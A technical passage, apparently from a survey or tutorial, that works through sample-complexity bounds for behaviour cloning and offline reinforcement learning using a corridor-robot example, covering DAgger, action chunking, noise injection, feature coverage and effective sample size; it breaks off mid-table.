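Neither bound improves when each demonstration contains more steps. Foster and colleagues show why with an example much like the corridor. It has two states, which can stand for a clear and a blocked corridor, and the state never changes during a run. Two candidate policies differ only when the corridor is blocked. Only the right action in a blocked corridor earns a reward.

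A demonstration in a blocked corridor identifies the right policy at its first step, and the other 49 steps repeat the same information. All 50 steps of a demonstration in a clear corridor fit both policies equally well. If 1 run in N is blocked, about 37% of datasets of N demonstrations contain no blocked run. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess gives a loss of H in 1 run out of N. Its expected loss is about 0.18 × H/N, even though it only has to choose between two policies. Asking the expert more questions doesn't help, because the environment determines whether the corridor is blocked.

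Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound has a different cause. In their problem, the environment draws a new state at every step, so a run of 50 steps contains 50 independent draws. But knowing the right action in a state at one step doesn't help predict the right action in that state at another step, so each draw helps with only one of the 50 steps.

Longer runs can help if the states vary within a run and the policy is the same at every step. Foster and colleagues mention a one-step problem repeated H times, where the loss as a share of the return falls as H grows. A run of H steps therefore counts as between one and H samples, depending on how quickly the situation changes during the run, and a worst-case theorem has to assume it counts as only one.

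### The two bounds in numbers

Suppose that there are 200 states, four actions and 50 steps, and that the team tolerates a loss of 1 out of a maximum return of 50. With one policy for all steps there are 4^200 deterministic policies, so log|Π| is 200 × log 4, or about 277. Leaving out constants, and log(1/δ) in the last row, the bounds give these numbers:

| What the learner has to learn | Bound on the loss | Trajectories needed |
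|---|---|---|
| A separate action for every state and step | SH²/N | 500,000 |
| The same, with known transition probabilities | SH^(3/2)/N | 71,000 |
| One action per state, shared across steps | HS log(A)/N | 14,000 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of H/log A, or about 36, but they are consistent because they apply to different sets of policies. If the policy may change at every step, log|Π| is H times larger, and Foster and colleagues' bound also grows with H².

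The constants matter about as much as the choice of theorem. Keeping the factor of 1/e from the missing mass reduces the 500,000 trajectories to about 184,000, but this guarantee holds on average over datasets. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a version for individual datasets, which needs about 950,000 trajectories at 95% confidence with the constants in their proof. At the same confidence, the 14,000 hardly changes if the policies are deterministic and the learner matches every demonstration. For the logarithmic loss, the factor of 8 raises the 14,000 to about 112,000.

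The corridor has 100 states, two actions and 1,000 demonstrations. SH²/N is 250, but the maximum return is only 50, so this bound is useless. The shared-policy bound is informative, at about 3.6 with 95% confidence. If the demonstrations were independent and the robot needed only one example each of a clear and a blocked corridor, its expected loss would be at most 50 × 0.005 × 0.995^1000, or about 0.0017. This is about 2,000 times smaller than the shared-policy bound, because both bounds must also hold for problems in which every state needs its own example.

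### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon, H, by training neural networks on demonstrations from other neural networks. Their tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure has to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots at enemies. They varied H from 50 to 500 and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average return stayed at 1.

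For a fixed number of demonstrations, the share of the expert's return that the learner lost hardly changed as H grew in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. A constant share means the unscaled loss grows in proportion to H, as the shared-policy bound predicts. If the loss had grown with H², the share would have risen tenfold. The paper tentatively attributes the improvement in BeamRider to longer runs containing more data.

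These conditions were favourable. The learner had the same network architecture as the expert, so the candidate policies included the expert's, and the experts acted deterministically. Walking for 500 steps also requires few skills beyond those needed to walk for 50.

The horizon mattered more in two other tasks. In one, a car has to change lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal. In the other, a small language model has to complete a sequence of brackets using exactly H symbols. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the loss rose slightly with H for the car and clearly for the brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex policies that longer versions of these tasks require. The expert networks' weights also grew with H, and more so for the brackets. Weight size is only a rough stand-in for log|Π|, but the explanation fits the theory, because even a bound with a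 single factor of H calls for more demonstrations per unit of return if log|Π| grows with the length of the task.

### What the count takes for granted

The calculation for the corridor shows where the premises of a count-based guarantee enter. The expected loss from never having recorded a blocked corridor is at most

H × p × (1 − p)^N,

which gave 0.0017 above.

The exponent is N only if the trajectories are independent. The actual dataset has only 20 independent draws, so the exponent is 20. The expected loss is about 0.23, more than 130 times what it would be with the same number of independent demonstrations.

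The formula also uses p both for how often the robot will meet a blocked corridor and for how often one occurred during recording. These rates are equal only if deployment follows the same distribution as the demonstrations. For the night log, where a person blocks the way in 1 run in 20,000, the expected loss is about 0.24 even if the runs are independent.

The candidate policies must include the expert's. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human demonstrator often perceives more than the robot does, so no policy available to the robot can reproduce the demonstrations. If the best candidate still errs at 0.1% of steps, Foster and colleagues' bound for a learner that counts mistakes keeps a term of about H² × 0.001, or 2.5 in a 50-step task, however many demonstrations there are. Continuous actions cause a related problem because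 a learner can rarely reproduce a steering angle exactly. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees based on counted mistakes or the logarithmic loss can fail for such actions.

The demonstrations must also come from the expert that the team wants to match. Sriraman and colleagues study demonstrations in which each expert action is replaced, with probability η, by one drawn from a noise distribution. The learner must perform as well as the expert would without the noise. In the worst case, the number of offline demonstrations needed grows roughly like (1 − η)^(−H). With η = 0.1 and H = 50 steps, only about 1 demonstration in 194 has no replaced actions.

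This is a coverage problem, because the behaviour policy now differs from the target policy and C* can be as large as (1 − η)^(−H). Sriraman and colleagues show that if the learner can query the noisy expert at the states the learner itself visits, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with H.

Finally, the guarantee limits the average loss. Driving into every person in the corridor lowers expected return by at most 0.25, so a policy that does this still meets a tolerated loss of 1 out of 50. Ruling that policy out requires a tolerated loss below 0.25. With 100 states and two actions, the shared-policy bound then requires about 14,500 independent demonstrations at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing that the robot loses its return in at most a tenth of the blocked runs requires ten times as many demonstrations.

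## When the learned policy leaves the expert's states

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the states the expert visits, but the policy must then act in the states it reaches itself. For expert demonstrations, C* is 1 regardless of which states the learner later reaches. The relevant ratio for a cloned policy is the maximum of d_learner(s, a)/μ(s, a), which compares the learner's occupancy with the data and is infinite if the learner reaches a state the expert never visits.

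The imitation bounds for discrete actions avoid this ratio by treating all return from the learner's first mistake onward as lost. But a learner that predicts a continuous action, such as a steering angle, is slightly wrong at every step, so it leaves the expert's states in every run. Its return then depends on how far it strays from those states and whether it can get back to them.

### Half a metre off the centre line

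Suppose the corridor robot has to keep to the centre line, and the expert's distance from it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The expert is then at least half a metre off at about 1 step in 1.7 million, so the 50,000 recorded steps contain 0.03 such steps on average. Even 10,000 runs would contain only about 0.3, and a more precise expert would provide even fewer.

The demonstrations show how to correct errors of 10 or 20 cm, and a policy that learned these corrections perfectly would rarely stray further. But suppose a steering error outweighs the corrections and moves the robot 2 cm further left at each step. After 25 steps the robot is half a metre off, and it spends the rest of the run in states that make up about 0.00006% of the data. The learner-to-data ratio is then at least 870,000.

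In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) describe a similar problem with a self-driving car at Waymo. They had 30 million examples of expert driving, or about 60 days of continuous driving, but the cloned policy still hit parked cars or got stuck behind them on narrow streets. They created artificial recoveries by shifting the midpoint of a recorded trajectory by up to half a metre along each axis, turning the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth path back to the original end point. They gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the policy would not learn to swerve. The artificial recoveries, together with training penalties for collisions and other bad behaviour, made the policy robust enough to drive a real car.

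### Recoverability and DAgger

How much a departure costs depends on whether the expert could repair it. Let Q_h(s, a) be the expected return from step h onwards if the robot takes action a in state s and the expert then takes over. Foster and colleagues define the recoverability parameter, here written κ, as

κ = max over all s, a and h of max{0, Q_h(s, expert's action) − Q_h(s, a)}.

κ is the most return that a single wrong action can lose when the expert controls all later steps. If the expert needs five steps to return to the centre line and the robot earns nothing during them, the mistake reduces the return by about 5. Driving into a person can lose the whole return of 50. Because κ is a maximum, one irreversible mistake anywhere makes it large for the whole problem.

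In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger, an algorithm that collects data in the states the learner visits. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels the visited states with the right actions, and the learner retrains on all the labels so far. After several rounds, the data include the states the learner tends to reach. The paper tested DAgger on two video games, including one in which the learner steers a racing car.

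DAgger's suboptimality is at most about κH log|Π|/N, where N is the number of labelled episodes. This is smaller by a factor of H/κ than the older H² bound for behaviour cloning. But Foster and colleagues' newer bound for behaviour cloning removes one factor of H for deterministic policies shared across steps, so DAgger has no proven advantage there, although it can still help when the policy differs between steps. The newer bound relies on matching the expert's actions exactly, so it doesn't show whether DAgger has an advantage for continuous actions such as steering angles.

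### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that small errors can grow exponentially even in an apparently forgiving environment. The next state is a fixed, smooth function of the current state and action, but the learner does not know this function. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The environment is also stable, both on its own and under the expert's control. For two runs with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, this means

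‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ cρ^t ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + c Σ_k ρ^{t−k} ‖u_k − u′_k‖,

where the sum runs over steps 1 to t, c is a constant and ρ is below 1. The effect of any one disturbance therefore fades exponentially.

In their hard problems, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to about N^(−a), where the exponent a depends on how difficult the expert's policy is to learn. Yet any algorithm that returns a smooth, deterministic policy has an execution error of at least a constant times

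min{1.05^H × N^(−a), 1/(ML²)}

on at least one problem in the class. L and M limit how steep and how curved the learned policy can be. The result also covers policies that add the same random noise in every state. With a = 1, cancelling the factor 1.05^H takes about 11 times as many demonstrations for 50 steps, 130 times for 100 steps and 17,000 times for 200 steps.

The proof centers on a pair of two-dimensional systems. The demonstrations vary only in the second coordinate, where the systems look identical. In one version of the first system, each step multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5, but a link to the second coordinate keeps the system stable. The expert's actions cancel this link, so a learner that copies them cancels it too. The learner's reaction to the first coordinate adds some number b to that coordinate's multiplier, making it 1.5 + b in the first system and −0.875 + b in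 the second.

The first system is stable only if b is between −2.5 and −0.5, and the second only if b is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value stabilizes both. At the best compromise, an error in the first coordinate grows by about 19% per step in either system. The demonstrations contain nothing about this coordinate, so the learner cannot identify the system from them. Taking no action would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

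If the environment may be unstable without the expert's control and the state has enough dimensions, the lower bound rises to a constant times min{2^H × N^(−a), 1}. This bound holds for every algorithm that learns only from expert demonstrations, including those whose policies are randomized or depend on history.

In the stable case, more complex policies can avoid the specific construction used to prove the theorem. They may react abruptly to small changes in state, commit to several actions at once, or vary their randomness with the state, as do diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In simulations of the hard system, ordinary behaviour cloning got worse at the task while its prediction error on held-out data fell. Purely random actions ended up with smaller errors than any learned policy.

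Better-spread data can also keep the execution error from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows at most linearly with H, apart from a term for states near or beyond the edge of the well-covered region, if the expert stabilises the environment, the policies are smooth, and the expert's states are spread out with a gradually changing density. Expert data have C* = 1 with or without this spread, so C* cannot distinguish the two cases.

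### Executing actions in chunks

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two practical remedies. The first, action chunking, changes the policy but not the data. The robot predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before observing again.

The theorem requires an environment that is stable on its own and a learned policy that would be stable in some simulated version of it. The necessary chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability and steepness constants. With chunks of at least that length, the execution error, measured as the squared distance from the expert's trajectory, is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, and this constant doesn't depend on H. Observing the state less often helps because a mistake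 can't affect the policy's later actions within the same chunk, while the environment damps the error.

In a simulated tool-hanging task with 100 expert trajectories, executing somewhat longer chunks of predicted actions greatly improved the success rate. Predicting several actions but executing only one had little lasting effect. The robot arm's low-level controller provided the necessary stability by moving the arm to each requested position. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking performed very badly.

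It is less clear how often real tasks meet the stability condition. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) disturbed a single action at each of many states in 12 simulated manipulation tasks and measured the effect over the next 24 steps. The error clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of states and clearly grew in 3% to 31%. In the rest, the change was less than twofold or too uncertain to classify. Giving the policy a new observation at every step seldom made a growing error shrink. These results give the theorem's assumption little support, but they don't refute it, because a decay of 2% per step would be too slow to count as shrinking in this test.

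### Adding noise to demonstrations

The second remedy changes the data by disturbing the expert's commands during recording, which forces the expert to demonstrate corrections. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced a method for choosing the disturbance. They record some demonstrations, train a policy on them, and measure how far its actions differ from the expert's. They then add noise that follows the same pattern as those errors to the next demonstrations, and scale it up if they expect the final policy to make larger errors.

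Four people used DART to teach a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per policy, the success rate was 49% for ordinary behaviour cloning and 79% for DART. Doubling the scaling factor for the noise DART adds reduced its success rate to 72%, possibly because the task became too hard for the demonstrators, though a gap of this size could be due to chance.

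Zhang and colleagues later proved a guarantee for a simpler method that adds noise of a fixed size σ to half of the runs and records the action the expert intended, without the noise. The environment may be unstable on its own, but the expert must be able to stabilise it, and both the dynamics and the policies must be smooth. If σ is below a limit set by this smoothness, the execution error is at most about

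(H/σ²) × the learner's error on the mixed data,

up to constants. The growth is therefore linear in H instead of exponential. This doesn't contradict the 2^H lower bound, which applies only to undisturbed expert data.

Noise added to the expert's actions doesn't have to reach every state, because the learner's mistakes also enter through actions and the environment amplifies both in the same directions. The directions in which errors grow fastest therefore get the most data.

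The noise-free half of the runs is also necessary. Noise shifts the expert's average path, and training only on noisy runs can leave an error of order σ⁴ that more data cannot remove. In HalfCheetah, recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the policy at high noise. When the intended actions were recorded, noise improved performance about as much as DAgger did, without running the learner during data collection.

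Laskey and colleagues, by contrast, found that untuned noise performed poorly and led to unsafe policies. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for each action component, while a typical setting in Zhang and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests works out to about 0.2.

Combining noise injection with action chunking can cause problems. In a noisy run, the expert's later actions respond to disturbances that hadn't happened when the chunk began. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) points out that a policy predicting the whole chunk from one observation may therefore treat useful corrections as unexplained variation.

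### Learning recoveries from someone else's data

A team may also have a large log from a worse policy. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) presents MILO, a method that uses such a log to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions. MILO then trains a policy in this model to match the expert's occupancy, using a small expert dataset, and penalizes the policy wherever the log has too little data for the model to be reliable.

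As in pessimistic offline reinforcement learning, the penalty means that the log has to cover only the expert's states and actions, so C* must be finite with the expert as the target policy and the log as the data. With n logged transitions and n_E expert state-action pairs, the suboptimality is at most about

H²√(C*S²A/n) + H√(log|F|/n_E),

leaving out constants, smaller terms and other logarithms. F is a set of candidate cost functions. With a large enough log, the second term dominates and grows only linearly with H. But for the corridor's 100 states and two actions, with C* = 1, the first term alone would require about 125 billion transitions for a loss of 1.

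The experiments needed far less data than that. For five simulated movement tasks, Chang and colleagues used logs of one million transitions and very small expert datasets, such as 100 state-action pairs for a humanoid. They then replaced the logs with ones from worse policies. The table gives MILO's return as a share of the expert's.

| Task | Original log | Log from a policy about half as good | Log from a random policy |
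|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The decline fits the theory, although the experiment varied the quality of the behaviour policy and did not measure coverage directly. The comparison with behaviour cloning also favours MILO, because Chang and colleagues scattered the expert samples across many trajectories to make the tasks harder. They note that behaviour cloning can master the same tasks from a single complete trajectory.

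### The price of wider data

Adding noise to the expert's actions makes demonstrations worse, but much less so than letting an untrained policy choose the actions. In Laskey and colleagues' simulated humanoid task, DART's noise reduced the expert's return during data collection by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. Poor performance matters more on a real humanoid, which can break or injure somebody if it falls. DAgger also requires people to label actions for situations the policy got into, which Laskey and colleagues describe as tedious.

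Choosing the noise level also takes work, since a team may have to record and train at several levels. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) estimates the level offline from the spread of a diffusion policy's predicted actions and from the policy's errors in following recorded trajectories. This method matched the best noise level found by trying several. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) avoids further recording by generating new observation-action pairs from the existing demonstrations.

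In the corridor, noise can push the robot half a metre off the centre line and make the expert steer it back, but the noise cannot put a person in the way. If somebody is already there, it could push the robot into them. Bansal and colleagues could include such cases safely because they altered recorded trajectories on a computer, and they deliberately kept some altered trajectories that ended in collisions. Their policy received a top-down drawing of the road, which is easy to redraw after moving the car. A policy that works from camera images would need a realistic new image each time the car was moved.

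## Coverage when no state is seen twice

A robot that steers by camera almost never records the same image twice, because the light, the sensor noise and its own position always differ slightly. If each image is a state, visit counts are almost always 0 or 1, and nearly every state in a new run is unseen, however many demonstrations there are. The learner therefore has to generalise from one state to another using features (numbers computed from the state and action) or, more generally, a set of candidate functions. Coverage then depends on the model as well as the data.

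### Counting samples in a direction

Suppose that the quantity to be learned, such as the expected return after an action, is a weighted sum of d features. Write φ for the vector of features and w for the unknown weights, so that the quantity is φᵀw. The data matrix adds up one term for each recorded transition:

Λ = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

If the observations have independent noise with variance σ², a least-squares prediction at φ has variance σ² × φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. The average of m direct observations at φ would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

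m = 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

This m is the number of samples in the direction φ: how many observations of exactly φ would give the same precision.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 transitions, 990 with the features (1, 0) and 10 with (0, 1). In the corridor, these could stand for a clear and a blocked way. Λ is then diagonal, and its entries are the counts, 990 for "clear" and 10 for "blocked". If the team doubles the clear transitions, the counts become 1,980 and 10. The count for a state that mixes the two features equally, with φ = (1, 1)/√2, rises only from 19.8 to 19.9, because it depends almost entirely on the feature with less data.

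If every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, m is the ordinary visit count. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) uses the same relation for learners that can explore. The learner receives a bonus of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, with a small constant added to the diagonal of Λ, for reaching states in poorly sampled directions.

### The pessimistic bound with features

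Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, put these directional counts into a guarantee. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities and expected rewards are both linear in known features. Their algorithm works like the tabular pessimistic one, except that it estimates values by regression and sets the penalty at step h to β/√m_h, where m_h is the directional count at that step. With high probability, the suboptimality is at most

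2β × Σ_h E[1/√m_h(s_h, a_h)],

where the expectation follows the optimal policy's path and β is proportional to dH, up to a logarithmic factor. As in the tabular case, poor coverage elsewhere does no harm. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can beat a constant times this sum without the factor β.

Suppose the optimal policy in the example meets "blocked" in 0.5% of its steps. The average of 1/√m is then about 0.033, of which the blocked corridor contributes only 0.0016. Doubling the clear examples lowers the average to 0.024 and improves the bound by 28%, but the robot's predictions in front of a person do not improve. The bound is also too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee here. For H = 50 and 95% confidence, it is about 1,300 even if the unspecified constant in β is 1, while the maximum return is 50.

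Feature coverage is a weaker requirement than a finite C*. Since μ(s, a) is at least d(s, a)/C*, the average of φφᵀ over the data is at least 1/C* times its average under the optimal policy, as a matrix inequality. Jin and colleagues show that an inequality of this kind is enough for a suboptimality of about d^(3/2)H²/√N. The inequality can hold even if C* is infinite, because other states in the data may cover the same feature directions.

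The theorem also needs less independence than most. The operator may choose actions in any way, even in response to earlier runs, as long as each reward and next state is a fresh random draw given the current state and action. The corridor's 20 sessions can satisfy this condition if "blocked" is part of the state. If none of them had a blocked corridor, the gap is visible in the data matrix, where the count for "blocked" is only the 1 contributed by the identity matrix that the algorithm adds to Λ to make it invertible. Copying a run raises the directional count but breaks the condition, because the copied outcomes are not fresh draws.

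### What generalisation can repair

An unseen state can have a high count if the recorded features span its own features. Half a metre off the corridor's centre line, or five of the expert's standard deviations, is a good test. Suppose that a learner fits the steering correction to 1,000 independent steps, using a polynomial in the distance. The expected data matrix gives these counts:

| Model of the correction | Samples on the centre line | Samples half a metre off |
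|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,000 | 38 |
| With a squared term | 667 | 3.2 |
| With squared and cubed terms | 667 | 0.43 |

Every row uses the same data. At a distance that the log almost certainly doesn't contain, the straight-line model's prediction is as precise as 38 direct observations would make it, while the cubic model's is less precise than a single observation would make it. A table with a separate entry for each distance would have no samples there.

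These counts measure only the noise in the fitted weights. If the expert steers much harder near the wall, the straight-line model still has a count of 38 there, but its prediction is wrong, and more steps near the centre line won't correct it. Similarly, a neural network might map a person in grey clothes in front of a grey wall to nearly the same features as an empty corridor. The count for that image would then be close to 990, even if the log contained no such person.

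Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying linear bounds to arbitrary deep-network features can give false confidence. He suggests fitting value functions by regression and checking on held-out data whether their errors grow with the horizon. This is a sensible test of the features, but held-out data from the same log can't reveal errors in situations missing from the log.

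### Good coverage is not enough

Even with finite C*, a learner may need further conditions on its candidate functions, which Jiang and Xie call expressivity assumptions. The basic one is realizability, meaning that the set of candidates contains the true value function, which gives the expected return after each state and action. A stronger one, Bellman completeness, requires that for any candidate, the expected reward plus that candidate's value at the next state is also in the set. Without it, regression errors can multiply from step to step. Linear Markov decision processes satisfy both conditions, but in general, adding candidates to the set can break completeness, so a larger network doesn't necessarily help.

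*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved that realizability and good coverage are not enough when the data are separate transitions, but its main construction relied on logs with states that no policy can reach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) found a similar failure with a more natural log, produced by a single behaviour policy. It studied policy evaluation, the task of estimating a given policy's expected return.

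The core of the example has three states at each step, labelled A, B and C, and two actions. The policy to be evaluated always takes action 1, which leads from A to B, from B to C and from C back to C, so by the third step it is always in C. The behaviour policy takes action 1 with probability 1/H², where H is the horizon. Otherwise it takes action 2, which from A or B stays in the same state half the time and leads to C the other half. Runs start in C half the time, in B with probability 1/(2H), and otherwise in A. The concentrability coefficient is of order H³, or 125,000 for H = 50 before constants. This means coverage is poor, but the coefficient grows only polynomially with the horizon.

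In a variant of this example, each state is replaced with so many images that none appears twice. The learner has only two candidate value functions, and each gives images of A the same values as images of B. The learner therefore cannot tell A from B and can do no better than treat them as one group.

For H = 50, the log contains at least 16 images of A for every image of B. Action 1 leads from A to B, which is in the same group, so in the merged data it seems to keep a run in the group with a probability of at least 94%. After 50 steps, the merged model still has about 2.6% of the evaluated policy's runs in the group, although they have all actually left by the third step. The share of the log's runs in the group roughly halves at each step. The ratio of the merged model's share to the log's share is the concentrability coefficient after aggregation, and it grows exponentially with H.

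Jia and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs a number of transitions at least proportional to this aggregated coefficient, up to logarithmic factors. They also give an algorithm whose data requirement is polynomial in it, so the aggregated coefficient rather than the ordinary one determines how hard evaluation is in the worst case. Aggregation can also help, since the coefficient is exactly 1 if all states at each step form a single group.

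### Whole trajectories

A whole trajectory contains information that separate transitions lack. In the example, a run that takes action 1 twice in a row always ends in C, which shows that the merged model is wrong. The behaviour policy takes action 1 at both of the first two steps in 1 run in H⁴, or about 1 in 6 million for H = 50, so the probability of such a run falls polynomially with H rather than exponentially.

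Jia and colleagues therefore insert extra steps between the original ones. In an extra step, action 1 leaves the state unchanged, while action 2 replaces it with a fresh draw from the log's state distribution at that point. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time, so the chance that ten extra steps include no replacement is about 1 in 1,000. After a replacement, the rest of the trajectory doesn't depend on what came before, so with enough extra steps, a whole trajectory gives little more information than separate transitions. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so its return doesn't change, and its concentrability coefficient at most doubles. Accurate evaluation still takes exponentially many trajectories.

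This settles the worst case, but a real robot rarely jumps to an unrelated state in the middle of a run. Jia and colleagues ask whether a learner could benefit from trajectories under milder assumptions.

Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) give one such set of assumptions in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*. The value function of every memoryless policy (one that depends only on the current state) must be linear in d known features. The data must be whole trajectories from one behaviour policy, and they must cover every policy with a coefficient of at most C. About C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories are then enough to find a policy within ε of optimal, regardless of the number of states.

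Linear values don't guarantee Bellman completeness. Suppose one action in a state earns 1 now and nothing later, and the other earns 0.5 now and 0.5 later. Both are worth 1, so a single feature with the same value for both actions can represent their values, but not the difference in their immediate rewards. If the learner's estimate of the later reward is slightly off, the two actions have different regression targets, and the feature can't fit both.

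This problem arises in states where the choice of action hardly affects the return, so the learner can skip them. It follows the recorded run through these states, adding up the rewards, until it reaches one where the choice matters. Skipping states where the choice affects the return by less than α lowers the return by at most about Hα, and the decision problem that remains has the completeness property that regression needs. Separate transitions can't be used this way, because each one ends at the next state and no other record continues from there.

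The states to skip aren't known in advance, so the learner evaluates every skipping rule of a certain form, discards those that leave the value estimates too uncertain, and chooses the remaining rule with the highest estimated return. Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to do this.

*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025) extends the result to policy evaluation, provided the learner knows the behaviour policy. It also reduces the number of trajectories needed to find a good policy to about C³H⁷d³/ε². For H = 50, two features, C = 2 and a loss of 1, that is still about 50 trillion trajectories before constants and logarithms.

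### How the assumptions differ

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that good coverage of the optimal policy is not enough to find a good policy, even with Bellman completeness. In the paper's example, one of two opening actions leads to images from group A and the other to images from group B. After group B, the recorded final action earns 1. After group A, it earns 0, while one of two actions missing from the log earns 1 and the other earns −2. The learner should therefore choose the opening action that leads to group B, but all the images have the same optimal value, so the candidate functions don't distinguish the groups.

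Some transitions show which image follows an opening action, and others show where an image leads. The learner can connect the two kinds only if the same image appears in both, which takes about √S transitions for S possible images, or a million for a trillion images. The only other clue is a difference in the opening rewards, which can be arbitrarily small. Guessing lowers expected return by about 0.5. Whole trajectories would solve this simple version, but not a longer one.

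| Work | Task | Value functions among the candidates | Policies the data cover | Data | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Either | Every policy's | Every policy | Separate transitions | Grows with the number of states |
| Jia and colleagues | Evaluation | The evaluated policy's | The evaluated policy | Whole trajectories | Exponential in H |
| Liu and colleagues | Finding a policy | The optimal policy's, with completeness | The optimal policy | Whole trajectories | Exponential in H in the worst case |
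| Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári | Finding a policy | Every policy's, linear | Every policy | Whole trajectories | Polynomial in C, H and d |
| Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan | Evaluation | Every policy's, linear | Every policy | Whole trajectories, known behaviour policy | Polynomial in C, H and d |

This result seems to differ from Jia and colleagues' opposite conclusion because it assumes that the same features represent the values of all policies, not just the one being evaluated. Linearity alone does not explain the difference. Jia and colleagues use only two candidate functions, so a learner could use their values as features, and the evaluated policy's value would be linear with d = 2. Coverage of a single policy doesn't explain it either, because their three-state example has a bounded coefficient for every policy. Representing all policies' values is a strong assumption about a camera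 robot's features, and a team cannot verify it by testing only the policy it plans to use.

A program can put a shuffled log back in order by matching the next image in one record to the starting image of another, so shuffling preserves the advantage of whole trajectories. Keeping only a random sample of transitions from each run destroys that advantage.

The positive results don't apply to a log of careful demonstrations, because its all-policy coefficient C is infinite.

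## Effective sample size under correlation and policy mismatch

Most of the guarantees so far assume independent transitions or trajectories, and the corridor log contains neither. To apply such a guarantee to the log, a team has to work out how many independent draws from the target policy would be equally informative. That number is smaller than the raw count because correlated observations partly repeat one another and data from a different policy only partly describe the target policy.

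Statisticians define the effective sample size of correlated data by the precision of an average. The average of n independent observations with variance σ² has variance σ²/n. If correlation raises that variance to V, the data are worth σ²/V independent observations. With ρᵢⱼ for the correlation between observations i and j, this works out to

n_eff = n² / Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ,

where the sum includes each observation's correlation of 1 with itself. Uncorrelated observations give n, and n identical ones give 1.

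### Neighbouring frames

Within a recording, the correlation between two frames usually depends on how far apart they are. If frames k steps apart have correlation ρ(k), the formula becomes

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) ρ(k)),

with the sum running over k from 1 to n − 1. In a long recording, the factor 1 − k/n is close to 1 wherever the correlation is still noticeable, which leaves n divided by 1 plus twice the sum of the autocorrelations. The simplest model, called AR(1), makes each value r times the previous one plus fresh noise. Then ρ(k) = rᵏ, the sum is r/(1 − r), and

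n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

Suppose the robot's distance from the centre line has a correlation of r = 0.9 between consecutive steps. By this formula, the 50 steps of a run are equivalent to 2.6 independent measurements of the average distance. (The full formula, which doesn't assume a long run, gives 3.2.) Doubling the frame rate gives 100 steps with r = √0.9 ≈ 0.95, which are still equivalent to 2.6 measurements. The training software would report twice as many transitions, but the estimated average would be no more precise.

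*Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) tested the AR(1) formula on synthetic data with r = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. For the same n, more correlated data gave larger errors. Plotting the error against n(1 − r)/(1 + r) instead of n put the three curves on a single line, so a learner needs six times as many samples at r = 0.8 as at r = 0.2 to reach the same error. This is good evidence for the formula on one kind of simulated process, but the autocorrelation of a real recording need not follow a single r.

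### Sessions and near-copies

Two runs from the same session share an operator, a place and a day, so they may be just as similar an hour apart as a minute apart. Suppose that any two of the m runs in a session have correlation r and that runs from different sessions have none. Then

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. The table applies the formula to the corridor log and to two ways of doubling it.

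| r within a session | 20 sessions of 50 runs | 20 sessions of 100 runs | 40 sessions of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
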